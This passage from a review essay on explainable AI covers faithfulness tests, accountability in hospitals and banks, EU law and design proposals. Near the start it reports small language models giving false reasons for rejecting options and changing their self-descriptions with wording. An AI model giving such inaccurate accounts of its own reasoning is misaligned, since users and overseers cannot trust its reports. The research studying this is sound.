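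A user might also ask a chatbot why it rejected an alternative. Rastogi (2026) tested such reasons on small language models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* One model had to choose a film and ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death to the profile, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length had no effect, so the stated reason seems to have mattered in this case.

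In one set of three models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but Rastogi couldn't confirm this in a second set. In about 32% of cases where a model gave a specific reason, the reason was false because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

Some researchers object to tests of this kind. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A person who says "I took the train because it was raining" hasn't lied by leaving out that a friend suggested it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes existing tests as unsuitable for language models' self-explanations, partly because removing a comma can unexpectedly change a model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats measuring faithfulness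 as an unsolved problem, since researchers can't observe the decision process directly and their indirect measures can disagree.

These objections are good reasons not to treat any percentage as a model's general level of honesty, but they don't help a user tell whether a particular fluent explanation is complete, partial or unrelated to the output.

### What a follow-up question can and can't settle

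Mathur and Desai describe this position in a scenario about a man planning a weekend trip. He asks a chatbot why it recommended a destination, and it replies that he had mentioned a child and outdoor activities, so it put family-friendly parks first. The answer satisfies him, but he can't tell whether those details shaped the recommendation or the chatbot found them in the conversation afterwards and built a reason from them.

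Asking again may not help, because the same model produces the next answer. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a change in wording can change how a model describes its own state, such as whether it is uncertain, even when that state stays the same. More questions may therefore give the user a longer, more coherent story without better evidence for it.

Pythia had one advantage, because it was explaining a different system and could draw on that system's code. Someone could check, for example, whether it had described the reset button's function correctly. But the code shows how the program breeds cats, not necessarily why one cat moved left instead of right. Users of Artemis could also change a setting and watch what happened without harming anyone, which isn't possible with most AI systems used at work.

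Conversation is most useful when the facts come from somewhere other than the chatbot. Mathur and Desai contrast a chart of the factors behind a patient's readmission risk score with a conversation about the same score. In the earlier hospital example, a separate calculation gave 18 points for the patient's admissions. A chatbot could report that figure to the nurse, explain what "points" means, and then turn to her question about home nursing. Its answers could be no more faithful than the calculation, but she could ask about the part she didn't understand. Before relying on the chatbot, the hospital would need to check that it still reports 18 when she asks, "Are you sure?"

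## The case for judging explanations by their part in accountable decisions

Procter and colleagues argue that an explanation is adequate only if it helps people justify their actions to others. If a nurse learns that earlier admissions account for 18 of the 40 points in a patient's score, she has a correct explanation of the score. But she may still have to tell a doctor why she telephoned this patient before another, and a year later the hospital may have to show that it cared for the patient properly.

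### The argument in four steps

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Professionals have to justify their decisions to colleagues and to the organisation they work for.
2. When an AI system contributes to a decision, its output and any explanation become material for that justification.
3. Whether the material is useful depends on who needs the justification, at what moment and in what setting. A saliency map might be enough for a second radiologist but mean little to a nurse in a treatment meeting.
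4. A test that leaves out these circumstances therefore can't show on its own that an explanation is adequate. Tests of faithfulness leave them out because they involve no users, and satisfaction ratings do so because they involve one user at a time.

If the argument is right, a faithful explanation can still be inadequate, but it doesn't follow that an unfaithful one can be adequate or that researchers can stop testing for faithfulness.

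The field studies support the first step well. Dr D at Urbanside, for example, was troubled by bone ages that she couldn't have justified to a colleague. There is less evidence for the second step, because most of the hospital systems gave no explanations and researchers have mainly seen professionals build justifications from outputs.

Procter and colleagues defend applying studies of paper forms and 1990s software to current AI on the grounds that people fit new technology into the social order they already have. They cite Harvey Sacks, who remarked of the telephone that technologies are "made at home in the world that has whatever organisation it already has". The nurses at Duke did something like this when they turned a risk score into an ordinary telephone call about a patient. But the social order can also change, as it did when the Dutch intelligence officers gained a new job and considerable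 influence.

### Earlier calls to treat explanation as social

Mittelstadt and colleagues had already urged XAI researchers to learn from how people explain things to each other. They relied heavily on Tim Miller's review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which identified three characteristics of everyday explanations.

Everyday explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else, as the radiologists did when they wondered why PROMAM had marked one stretch of an artery and not another. Explanations are also selective, because most events have many causes and people mention only the one or two that matter to the listener. A cause the listener already takes for granted is a poor choice, however large its effect. Finally, explanations are social. The speaker adapts them to what the listener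 believes and can follow, and the two may argue before they settle on one.

Miller also found that people tend to ask for explanations when something seems abnormal to them. This fits the idea that natural accounts need no explanation.

Mittelstadt and colleagues concluded that XAI needed interactive methods to help people discuss and contest decisions. They also noted the difference between asking how a system arrived at its prediction and asking why anyone should believe the prediction is correct. An attribution method such as SHAP answers the first question, but a doctor defending a diagnosis to colleagues has to answer the second, and usually also explain why it was right to act on the prediction.

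In Miller's account, an explainer and a listener work towards a shared understanding. Procter and colleagues go further by considering people outside this conversation. In a hospital, the listener may then have to satisfy a second reader, a treatment meeting or an auditor. A radiologist could fully understand why the software marked a patch and still have nothing suitable to write on the form.

### Do accurate systems need to give reasons?

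In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues that medicine has never depended on explanations as much as people suppose. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible theories about the body have also led doctors to use treatments that turned out not to help. In London's view, good evidence that a treatment works is what justifies it, and hospitals should ask for the same kind of evidence about an AI system for the specific task they want it to do. Accepting lower accuracy to get an explanation could harm patients.

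Breast screening now provides evidence of this kind. European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries don't have enough experienced radiologists to keep doing this. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, tested whether software could help. It randomly assigned women, with equal probability, to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk cases to one radiologist and high-risk cases to two, and helped the radiologists make decisions.

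*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for more than 105,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has found nothing. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher as no worse than standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with an uncertainty range of 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening met that standard, although the trial didn't show that it reduced interval cancers.

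Screening with AI support also found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both methods gave correct results for the same share of women without cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results by then.

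These results are much better than those of the ImageChecker trial, and they strengthen London's case. MASAI compared screening with and without the software, so it didn't measure what reasons from the software would have added. But a screening programme deciding whether to adopt the software can learn far more from MASAI than from saliency maps.

Procter and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies. The first is that a system's accuracy can vary between types of abnormality, datasets and settings, and can change over time. They think these differences and changes will be hard to detect without accounts of the system's behaviour.

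Recent research confirms that accuracy varies. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of the software used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%, so the update brought no improvement where radiologists most needed help. A hospital that knew only the overall accuracy would have missed this. The researchers found it by counting results for each type of cancer, without needing an explanation of any single output.

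Another study gives better support for explaining individual results. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers from screening with three-dimensional X-rays. An AI model had marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in another 11. An evaluator who looked only at risk scores might count some of those 11 as successes, because the software had flagged a woman who did have cancer. A radiologist who followed the mark would have examined healthy tissue and might well have dismissed the alarm. In such a case, even the limited explanation a mark provides affects whether an accurate score is useful.

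In their second reply, Procter and colleagues argue that radiologists keep showing they are trustworthy through the way they work, and that their colleagues expect them to continue doing so. This is a fair description of radiologists but a weak reply to London, because a hospital could keep checking an AI system by publishing its error rates every month, without explaining any particular result.

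The third reply is the most important. Even if a system performed as well as a radiologist, clinicians would have to justify what they did with its results, and they would need accounts of its behaviour to do so.

This is true of some decisions but not all. Suppose a woman in a programme like MASAI learns that she has an interval cancer, and asks why only one radiologist read her mammogram. The hospital could reply that the software had rated her scan as low-risk, and that a randomised trial had found this approach no worse than having two readers. Colleagues would probably accept that as a proper justification, as they would if a doctor cited a drug trial, even though it doesn't explain how the network produced her score.

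Suppose the radiologist wants to call a woman back because of an area the software marked, but the second reader thinks the area is harmless. Trial results for 105,000 women won't settle whether this patch of tissue is suspicious. The two radiologists need something to point at, although they may find it on the film without the software's help.

London is therefore right that good evidence of accuracy, which is itself a kind of account, can justify using a system, but Procter and colleagues are right that such evidence often can't justify a decision about one person. It doesn't follow that professionals always need an explanation of the model, since the radiologists and nurses in the earlier cases often managed with reasons about the patient.

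### When a useful explanation is false or one-sided

An explanation can be wrong and still help someone justify a decision. This is a serious problem for the argument, because someone defending a bad decision also needs explanations to justify it.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. In a cooperative situation, the people who give and receive an explanation want the same thing. For instance, a company that builds software for detecting skin cancer wants the doctors who use the software to understand it. In an adversarial situation, the two sides' interests conflict. A bank that has refused someone a loan knows the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has an incentive to provide one that is hard to challenge.

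Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are ambiguous enough for the bank to choose one that suits it without lying, and that nobody outside is likely to notice. One source of ambiguity is the choice of comparison, an issue Mittelstadt and colleagues raise about attribution methods. To measure how much a salary mattered, the method has to compare it with some other salary, and there is no obviously correct one.

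Suppose a bank adds 10 points for every €1,000 of monthly income and deducts 12 points from anyone who lives in a certain district. Mr Smith, who lives there and earns €2,000, doesn't get his loan. The bank can compare him with all its applicants or with the applicants at his local branch.

| | Mr Smith | All applicants | Contribution | Applicants at his branch | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
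| Monthly income | €2,000 | €2,500 on average | −5 | €2,300 on average | −3 |
| Lives in the district | Yes | 10% | −10.8 | 90% | −1.2 |

The applicant lost most of his points because of where he lives if he is compared with all applicants, but because of his income if he is compared with his neighbours. Both calculations are correct, and a bank that feared a discrimination complaint would prefer the second.

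An outside examiner might not be able to help him much. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can at best check whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and both of these explanations are. If the examiner has enough access to test the system more thoroughly, they think it is better to test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the bank treats similar applicants from different districts.

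In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) shows how a company could unintentionally end up with a one-sided explanation. He asked 800 people to imagine that a bank's AI system had refused them a loan of €1,500. The case came from a real dataset, and the applicant was a woman whom the system would have accepted if she had been a man. He told half the participants that the system used gender and showed the other half a version that left gender out. He then divided each half into four groups of about 100 and gave the groups different explanations or none.

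The table gives the results for the people who saw the sexist version.

| Explanation | What it contained | Made a critical comment | Wanted to contest the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the list of inputs | 55% | 58% |
| Points table | Points for each input, with fewer for women | 51% | 55% |
| Shapley values | A chart of how much each input mattered | 55% | 66% |
| Counterfactual | Changes to the loan that would have led to approval | 38% | 37% |

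People who got the counterfactual explanation learned that the system would have approved a loan of €3,000 to €4,000, or one repaid in under 12 months. Both statements were true of the model. But these people made no more critical comments than those who got the same explanation from a system that ignored gender (38% and 39%). A company that tested several explanations and kept the one that attracted the fewest complaints would choose the counterfactual explanation.

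The experiment has weaknesses. Because applicants can't change their gender, the counterfactuals covered only the size and length of the loan, so they unsurprisingly didn't reveal the sexism. With about 100 people in each group, the drop in critical comments was statistically significant but the drop in willingness to contest was not. The points table is also unreliable evidence. In the appendix, the applicant's points add up to 243, above the 210 she needed, but the text gives her total as 201. The result for counterfactuals doesn't depend on this mistake.

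Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, call such explanations "cherry-picked" and warn that they can create an "illusion of accountability". In one example, a bank tells a woman that she would have received a loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for a smaller amount, but deliberately leaves out that she would also have received it if she were a man. They also distinguish the question of why the system refused someone credit from the question of why that person isn't creditworthy. A model can refuse people because of something that merely correlates with unpaid debts, so an applicant who takes the bank's answer to the first question as an answer to the second may form a false belief about herself.

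Hospitals are more cooperative than loan disputes, but people there can also accept a bad result because it comes with an explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed patients described in written cases with chest X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Accurate AI predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the system also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. Some clinicians instead saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and their accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Explanations should have helped them notice that something was wrong, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when explanations were added, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

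Explanations can do better when they make it easier to check the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people who also got an explanation accepted less of the wrong advice, because following the explanation took less effort than solving the maze themselves. Explanations did not have this effect in easy mazes. A highlighted X-ray saves less work, because the clinician still has to interpret the highlighted area.

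Procter and colleagues could reply that their argument never made faithfulness optional. They criticise the radiologists' private system biographies as likely to be partial and inaccurate, which wouldn't matter if professionals only needed something to tell a colleague. This is a good reply, but it means that helping people justify decisions can't be the whole test. An explanation should also make a decision harder to justify when there aren't good reasons for it. A researcher could measure this by giving professionals both correct and incorrect outputs, as Jabbour and colleagues did, and then asking them to defend their decisions to a colleague.

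The reply works less well for disputes. A hospital has an interest in finding out that its software is biased, because it wants its patients to recover, but a bank facing a complaint may not want the complaint to succeed. Even the cooperative relationship between doctor and patient becomes adversarial if the patient sues. Bordt and colleagues themselves count medical diagnosis as cooperative only "to a degree".

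### Who gets the blame?

In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) raise a different worry, about accountability in the everyday sense. Many people support XAI because they expect it to help trace a harmful decision back to the people responsible. Lima and colleagues think it could have the opposite effect.

The argument starts from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that blaming people is a response to the reasons they acted on. A system that gives reasons for its decisions may therefore look like something people can blame. It may also seem more capable and deliberate than a system that gives none, and people tend to place more blame on those who could have prevented a harm or who meant to cause it. People would then blame the software, which can't pay compensation or be punished, instead of the company that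 built it.

Blame could also shift to the people affected by the decision. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have received a loan if she had offered more collateral. This doesn't help her much if she has nothing else to offer, but if she is refused again, others may think that she had her chance. Lima and colleagues compare this to American employment law, which requires victims of some kinds of discrimination to prove it. An explanation that seems to give them the means to do so could leave them with a burden of proof they can't really meet.

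A company could encourage both shifts on purpose. Lima and colleagues cite earlier work on "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a questionable decision by attributing it to an algorithm. An algorithm that appears to explain its own decisions would make this much easier.

All this is plausible, but Lima and colleagues argue for it without testing it experimentally. They cite studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm, including one about bail decisions in which people blamed the AI about as much as human judges. These studies show that people will blame a machine, but not that they blame it more when its decision comes with an explanation. Researchers could test this fairly easily by describing the same harmful decision to two groups, giving only one of them an explanation, and asking both how much blame the system, the company and the applicant deserve.

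Procter and colleagues have a partial answer, because in their account a person always presents the decision. A clinician who has to defend a treatment to the team is unlikely to succeed by saying "the computer gave its reasons", just as Dr I at Urbanside couldn't rely on a missing mark. In such workplaces, having to justify decisions to colleagues makes it harder to blame the machine.

Judging explanations by their part in accountable decisions may put too much blame on the clinician. Lima and colleagues briefly note that people who use a system can take on responsibility that belongs to its designers, because the users are closest to the harm. A radiologist can answer for how she read the film, but not for an explanation method that highlighted the wrong area because of a programming error. Sepsis Watch's instruction that clinicians interpret its scores alongside other information was sensible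 medical advice, but it could also help a developer in a dispute over fault. If organisations want explanations to support fair decisions about blame, they have to decide beforehand what the developers will answer for, because an explanation of a single output can't settle that.

### What if the local standards are bad?

Ethnomethodologists try to describe how people work without judging that work by outside standards. Procter and colleagues call their method "indifferent" to such standards. This indifference is useful in fieldwork, as Garfinkel's study of clinic records showed.

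It causes difficulties, however, for evaluating explanations. If a good explanation is one that helps people justify decisions in a way their colleagues accept, then an explanation can apparently be good in a workplace where colleagues accept bad reasons. One example would be the Dutch police station, where managers justified deployments by citing forecasts that their staff had largely stopped using. Similarly, if everyone in a loan department believes that people from a certain district can't be trusted, an explanation that cites the district will satisfy them all.

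One answer is that describing a practice doesn't mean approving of it, and that critics need good descriptions. Nobody would have discovered the problem at the police station if Waardenburg hadn't spent months working there, since a survey of the managers would have shown that they were satisfied with the AI.

Many workplaces also have their own ways of discovering that accepted reasons are bad. In breast screening, a second radiologist checks the first, auditors monitor performance, and the programme counts interval cancers. These checks can show that a radiologist misses too many tumours, even if the radiologist's reasons always sound right to colleagues. Procter and colleagues add that radiologists may also have to answer to professional associations, legal authorities and patients' representatives outside their own clinic. The Dutch police, by contrast, had no measurable criteria for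 judging their forecasts.

These answers don't fully meet the objection. They show that local standards can be corrected from within, but not what to do when the standards conflict or when nobody corrects them. Procter and colleagues also need more than description, because they want AI to be trustworthy and cite with approval the aim of supporting "well-placed trust". A researcher can find out whether people trust a system by watching them work. Judging whether that trust is well placed also requires knowing how often the system is wrong and deciding what error rate is acceptable.

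Mittelstadt and colleagues look to debate for standards. They note that everyday explanations resemble arguments, in which people make claims and support them, and they compare this with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a rule is justified if everyone affected could accept it in an open discussion. They also recognise that people can reasonably disagree about the standards for automated decisions, and that democratic processes may have to settle these disagreements. On this view, an explanation should be as useful to someone who disputes a decision as to someone who defends it. Ethnomethodologists can't derive this moral and political requirement from observing how people work, but they can find out whether a particular explanation meets it.

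### A refused phone contract

A debate like this has to include the people the decisions affect, who are often outside the organisation. Procter and colleagues acknowledge that they have considered only accountability within organisations. A patient, a borrower or someone living on a heavily patrolled street doesn't share the knowledge that makes an account complete for a colleague.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case, C-203/22, that shows how much this matters. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't sufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know how the firm had reached this result, and the data protection authority ordered it to tell her. The firm resisted, arguing in part that its method was a trade secret. The dispute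 came before a court in Vienna, which asked the European court what the law required.

Inside the phone company, "She didn't pass the credit check" would presumably have been enough to explain the refusal to any colleague who asked, because everyone there knew what a credit check was for and that staff were supposed to follow it. The customer could not have learned from that sentence whether the firm had confused her with somebody else, used an old address or treated her unfairly.

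The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The judges held that this means the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, clearly enough for her to understand which data it used and how. A complicated formula wouldn't meet this requirement, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

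The judges also ruled that a firm wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the authority or the court, which then decides by weighing the firm's interest against the customer's.

The ruling requires an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the firm actually did, and to suit its recipient. Computer scientists and sociologists have tended to study these two requirements separately. The explanation is also meant to help the customer challenge the decision, a purpose missing from most of the workplace studies.

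John-Mathews's experiment makes the judges' suggestion about counterfactuals less reassuring. The firm might truthfully tell the customer that she would have passed with a higher income, but leave out that she would also have passed if she lived across the river. Unless she or the authority asks about her address, the more important fact could stay hidden. The authority can examine the withheld information, which makes this kind of selection riskier for the firm, but someone has to suspect it first.

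The right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It may therefore not cover a person whose case an employee has genuinely considered with the help of AI. Bordt and colleagues examined the EU's draft AI Act in 2022 and found no general duty to explain such decisions there either.

Article 86 of the final Act contains a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of results from certain high-risk AI systems, including many of those used for recruitment and credit scoring, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure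 and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026) reports that they postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another. The systems Article 86 refers to are in the first group, so people may be unable to use the right in practice before 2 December 2027, even if the date for Article 86 itself hasn't changed.

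The wording of Article 86 is closer to Procter and colleagues' view than to most XAI research, because it requires an explanation of the system's part in a decision rather than of how the model works inside. To give that explanation truthfully, an organisation has to know what its staff did with the system's output.

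## Proposals for design and for further study

An organisation that has to explain an AI system's part in a decision needs to know what the system did and how its staff used the output. Recording this at the time is easier than reconstructing it a year later. Sociologists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to record it, including one that predates LIME by twenty years.

### Software that accounts for itself

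In *Technomethodology* (1996), the ethnomethodologist Graham Button and the computer scientist Paul Dourish proposed that software should continuously offer accounts of its own behaviour while people use it. Most software isn't accountable in Garfinkel's sense, because users can't see what it is doing.

Software designers hide a program's workings so that users can drag a file into a folder without thinking about disks and cables. This works well until something goes wrong. In an example from Dourish and Button, someone drags a large set of files onto a folder that is actually on another computer across a network. A progress bar appears and reaches 40%, then the copying fails. The 40% could mean that 40% of the files arrived, that the user's computer had read 40% of them from its own disk, or even that every file got 40% of the way.

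Their solution was to show copying as a path through several "data buckets", places where data waits before moving on. A "flow strategy" controls each move from one bucket to the next. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 files to show how this could help.

| Stage | Files that had reached it when copying failed |
|---|---|
| Read from the user's disk | 400 |
| Sent over the network | 350 |
| Written to the other computer's disk | 300 |

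If the bar measures the first stage, "40%" is correct, but only 300 files are safe. A user who can see the path and which point on it the bar measures knows to send the other 700 again. Dourish and Button wanted this information to be available all the time, not only after a failure, because a user may want to know whether the copying will finish before their lift home arrives.

Dourish and Button considered a simpler fix, using different icons for folders on the user's own computer and those elsewhere. But copying can also vary with the distance, the network traffic, the type of file and what other people are doing, and designers can't prepare an icon for every combination. They concluded that an account has to arise while the program runs, in the circumstances of that particular copy. Suchman had reached a similar conclusion about instructions for the photocopier.

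Their design also deals with faithfulness. The program contains a model of its own workings, and the two are causally connected, so a change in either changes the other. LIME and SHAP have no such connection to the network they explain, so researchers have to test how well the explanations match it.

It would be hard to do the same for a neural network. Designers built the stages of file copying and can name them, and users know what "sent" and "written" mean. A network that scores patients also has intermediate stages, but they wouldn't match anything a nurse would recognise from the ward. The idea is more promising for the software around the network. A sepsis system could show which version of the model had run, when the latest blood results had arrived and which measurements were missing. A doctor who saw that a score relied on six-hour-old results could order new ones without knowing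 how the network had weighed the old ones.

Dourish and Button left open how designers should choose what to include in a system's account of its own behavior. Their account of copying mentions files but not the hardware that moves them, because they assumed that users care about files. Designers making this kind of choice for a hospital system need to know a good deal about the work done there.

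### The study programme of 2020

In 2020, Procter and colleagues set out a programme of research to find out what people at work need from an AI system's accounts. They listed four requirements:

- Users must be able to understand the accounts in a range of circumstances and remain in charge of their decisions.
- The accounts must also help colleagues work together, since people who share a decision have to make sense of each other's actions.
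- Researchers must understand how the accounts change working practices, so that people can still do their work on time and dependably.
- Researchers must also examine what happens when an organisation keeps the accounts and uses them to hold staff responsible for past actions.

XAI researchers have mostly worked on helping people understand AI systems. The record-keeping requirement is easy to overlook because spoken explanations usually leave no trace. Nobody can look up what a radiologist asked a colleague about a mark on a mammogram, but if she opens an explanation on a screen, the hospital can store the time, what she saw and what she decided next.

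Procter and colleagues planned to combine interviews with ethnography and then involve users in the design. They chose three areas of work: digital pathology (in which doctors examine tissue samples on a screen), assistive technologies, and air traffic control. Ethnographers already knew the last of these well. A 1992 study had shown that controllers' decisions were dependable partly because of social uses of their equipment that designers tended to neglect.

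By the time of *Holding AI to Account*, Procter and colleagues had begun fieldwork with pathologists who diagnose cancer, to find out where AI systems were most likely to affect the pathologists' work. They planned to extend the fieldwork to other settings. They had also developed a design proposal from their earlier studies of breast cancer care.

### A shared record of the system's behaviour

The mammogram readers in those studies had interpreted the tool's marks by remembering where it had put earlier ones. Procter and colleagues propose replacing these private memories with a shared system biography, a database that a hospital would add to with every case. It would contain:

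- the cases the system has classified, including those used to train it, and its output for each
- the correct answer for each case, once doctors know it
- the explanations that users looked at and how they used them
- the decisions that users made and how they justified them.

A user with a new case would choose the features that matter and search for earlier cases that share them. Cai and colleagues built a similar tool in 2019, after noticing that pathologists sometimes went online to find images resembling a difficult prostate biopsy. Their tool searches a collection of diagnosed images instead. For mammograms, one obvious feature would be the part of the breast, which readers already used to judge whether to take a mark seriously. A search that finds nothing would also be useful, since the system may be less reliable on a case unlike any it has processed.

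In an invented example, a radiologist sees a mark near the edge of an image and searches for earlier marks like it. Later that day, she does the same for a rarer type of mark.

| Type of mark | Similar marks in the record | Proved to be cancer | Share | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 400 | 12 | 3% | About 5% |
| Rarer | 60 | 0 | 0% | About 5% |

For the common type of mark, the radiologist can tell a colleague that about one in 33 has been on a cancer. This is a better account than "it's often along the edge of the film" because the colleague can check it. But it isn't enough to decide what to do about this woman, and the radiologist still has to find her reasons on the image. Dismissing all 400 marks would have missed 12 cancers, and acting on all of them would have meant ordering tests for 388 harmless features.

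The result for the rarer type looks more reassuring than it is. Suppose that 5% of such marks are really on cancers. Each mark then has a 95% chance of being harmless, and the chance that 60 in a row are harmless is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, which is unlikely but possible. The upper 95% limit is the share of marks on cancers at which the chance of such a run is exactly 5%, and here that share is just under 5%.

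If the true rate were 3%, as for the common type, the chance of 60 harmless marks in a row would be about 16%, so she has no good reason to think that the rarer type is safer, let alone that its marks are never on cancers. She can say, "We haven't found a cancer under one of these yet, but we've only had 60."

Both results also depend on what doctors later found out. When a radiologist dismisses a mark, the woman usually has no further tests, and a cancer there may be found only years later. If doctors had established the outcome for only 15 of the 60 rarer marks, the upper limit would be about 18%. A search result should therefore show how many outcomes are known, and not count a dismissed mark as harmless just because no cancer has been reported.

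The figure also depends on which features the radiologist chooses. If she narrows her search for the common type to women with dense breasts, she might find 50 marks and four cancers, or 8%. Both 3% and 8% would be correct, much as both explanations of Mr Smith's refused loan were. She may have a good medical reason to prefer one comparison, but someone who had already made up her mind could keep searching until she found a figure that suited her. The hospital would therefore have to save the search along with the result.

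### How readers, teams and auditors would use it

The record would give a radiologist more than percentages, since she could see which explanations her colleagues had used in similar cases and what they had decided. Procter and colleagues expect this to help radiologists learn together about the system's strengths and weaknesses, and so maintain their professional vision as the tools change.

In a treatment meeting, the record would have to make sense to nurses and surgeons as well as radiologists. Procter and colleagues leave open who should adapt it. The clinician presenting the case could do it, as she already does with other evidence, or the designers could build different views into the software. The team could also add to the record what it learned from the case. All this takes time, however, and Procter and colleagues acknowledge that new displays could disrupt a meeting that follows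 a settled order.

An auditor would instead ask whether the system's performance has changed. Of the 12 cancers among 400 marks, two might be in the first 200 marks and ten in the last 200. The share would then have risen from 1% in the first half to 5% in the second, although it would still be 3% overall. The auditor would want to know whether the patients, the X-ray equipment or the software had changed. British radiologists already undergo regular checks of this kind, and Procter and colleagues want AI systems to have them too.

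They see the biography as both a formal account of the whole system and a source of situated accounts for particular cases. It would work better as the formal account, because a list of similar cases is tailored to the case in hand but not necessarily to the person reading it. Nothing in the database will correct someone who takes "none of 60" to mean "safe".

### Notes on what colleagues did

In 2021, Ehsan and colleagues introduced social transparency, which means adding notes to an AI system's output about who did what with it, when and why. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) illustrates the idea with a scenario from their study, in which an AI system suggests a price to a salesperson.

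The researchers used scenarios in interviews with people from fields where AI contributes to decisions. Scenarios are a sensible way to learn what people might want from a design before it is built, but they can't show how people would use the notes under pressure. Healthcare was one of the fields, though Procter and colleagues point out that none of the participants was a healthcare professional.

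Suppose the salesperson sees a note from a colleague who offered the same customer a lower price in March because a delivery was late. The note gives the salesperson a reason to depart from the price the AI suggested today, even though it doesn't explain that suggestion. The model probably couldn't have taken this reason into account.

*Explainable AI Reloaded* stresses that social transparency doesn't require changing the model or having access to its workings, so a hospital could use it with an outside vendor's product. Notes of this kind would also have helped the Dutch police managers, who didn't know that their intelligence officers had largely replaced the forecasts.

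The notes are less useful than a system biography in one respect, because they may not include the outcome. A newcomer who reads that ten colleagues rejected the suggested price will probably reject it too, even if all ten lost the sale.

### Who, what and how

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, propose that designers ask who needs the explanation, what needs explaining, and how to deliver it before they choose an explanation method. They divide recipients into four groups: developers, who want to improve the model; operators, such as doctors, who use its output; validators, such as auditors, who check it; and subjects, the people whom the decisions affect.

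They apply the questions to an imaginary hospital whose model predicts whether patients with heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The user is a clinician with little time. They choose SHAP because she needs the factors behind one patient's score and the hospital lacks the resources for heavy computation. They suggest a bar chart with the most important factors at the top, because clinicians are used to structured data.

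Unusually, Dhar and colleagues then criticise each of these choices. Designing for the clinician leaves out the patient and treats a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor as the same kind of user. If poorer patients have had more hospital admissions because they had less access to medicines, a chart that shows "previous admissions" at the top may make a social inequality look like a medical fact.

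The chart is also a doubtful choice by their own account, since their overview of methods lists the group that includes SHAP as most suitable for developers and validators. They rely on good presentation to make it work for a clinician, which would be hard, because Kaur and colleagues found that very few people with machine-learning experience could say what the length of a SHAP bar meant.

The framework helps designers notice whom they have left out. But it treats the recipient as the last person who needs an explanation, whereas the clinician may have to explain her decision to a colleague, the patient and whoever later reads the patient's record. Designers could add a question about who will need an explanation from the first recipient. They would still have to answer it in advance, and Dourish and Button's point about file copying suggests that they won't foresee every case.

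### Explanation as a task for the organisation

Even a well-designed explanation is of little use to a breast radiologist who has three minutes per patient. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, therefore looks at how employers could organise work so that people have the time, colleagues and authority to question AI. He draws on two company case studies of predictive maintenance, in which software uses sensor readings to warn that a machine may soon fail.

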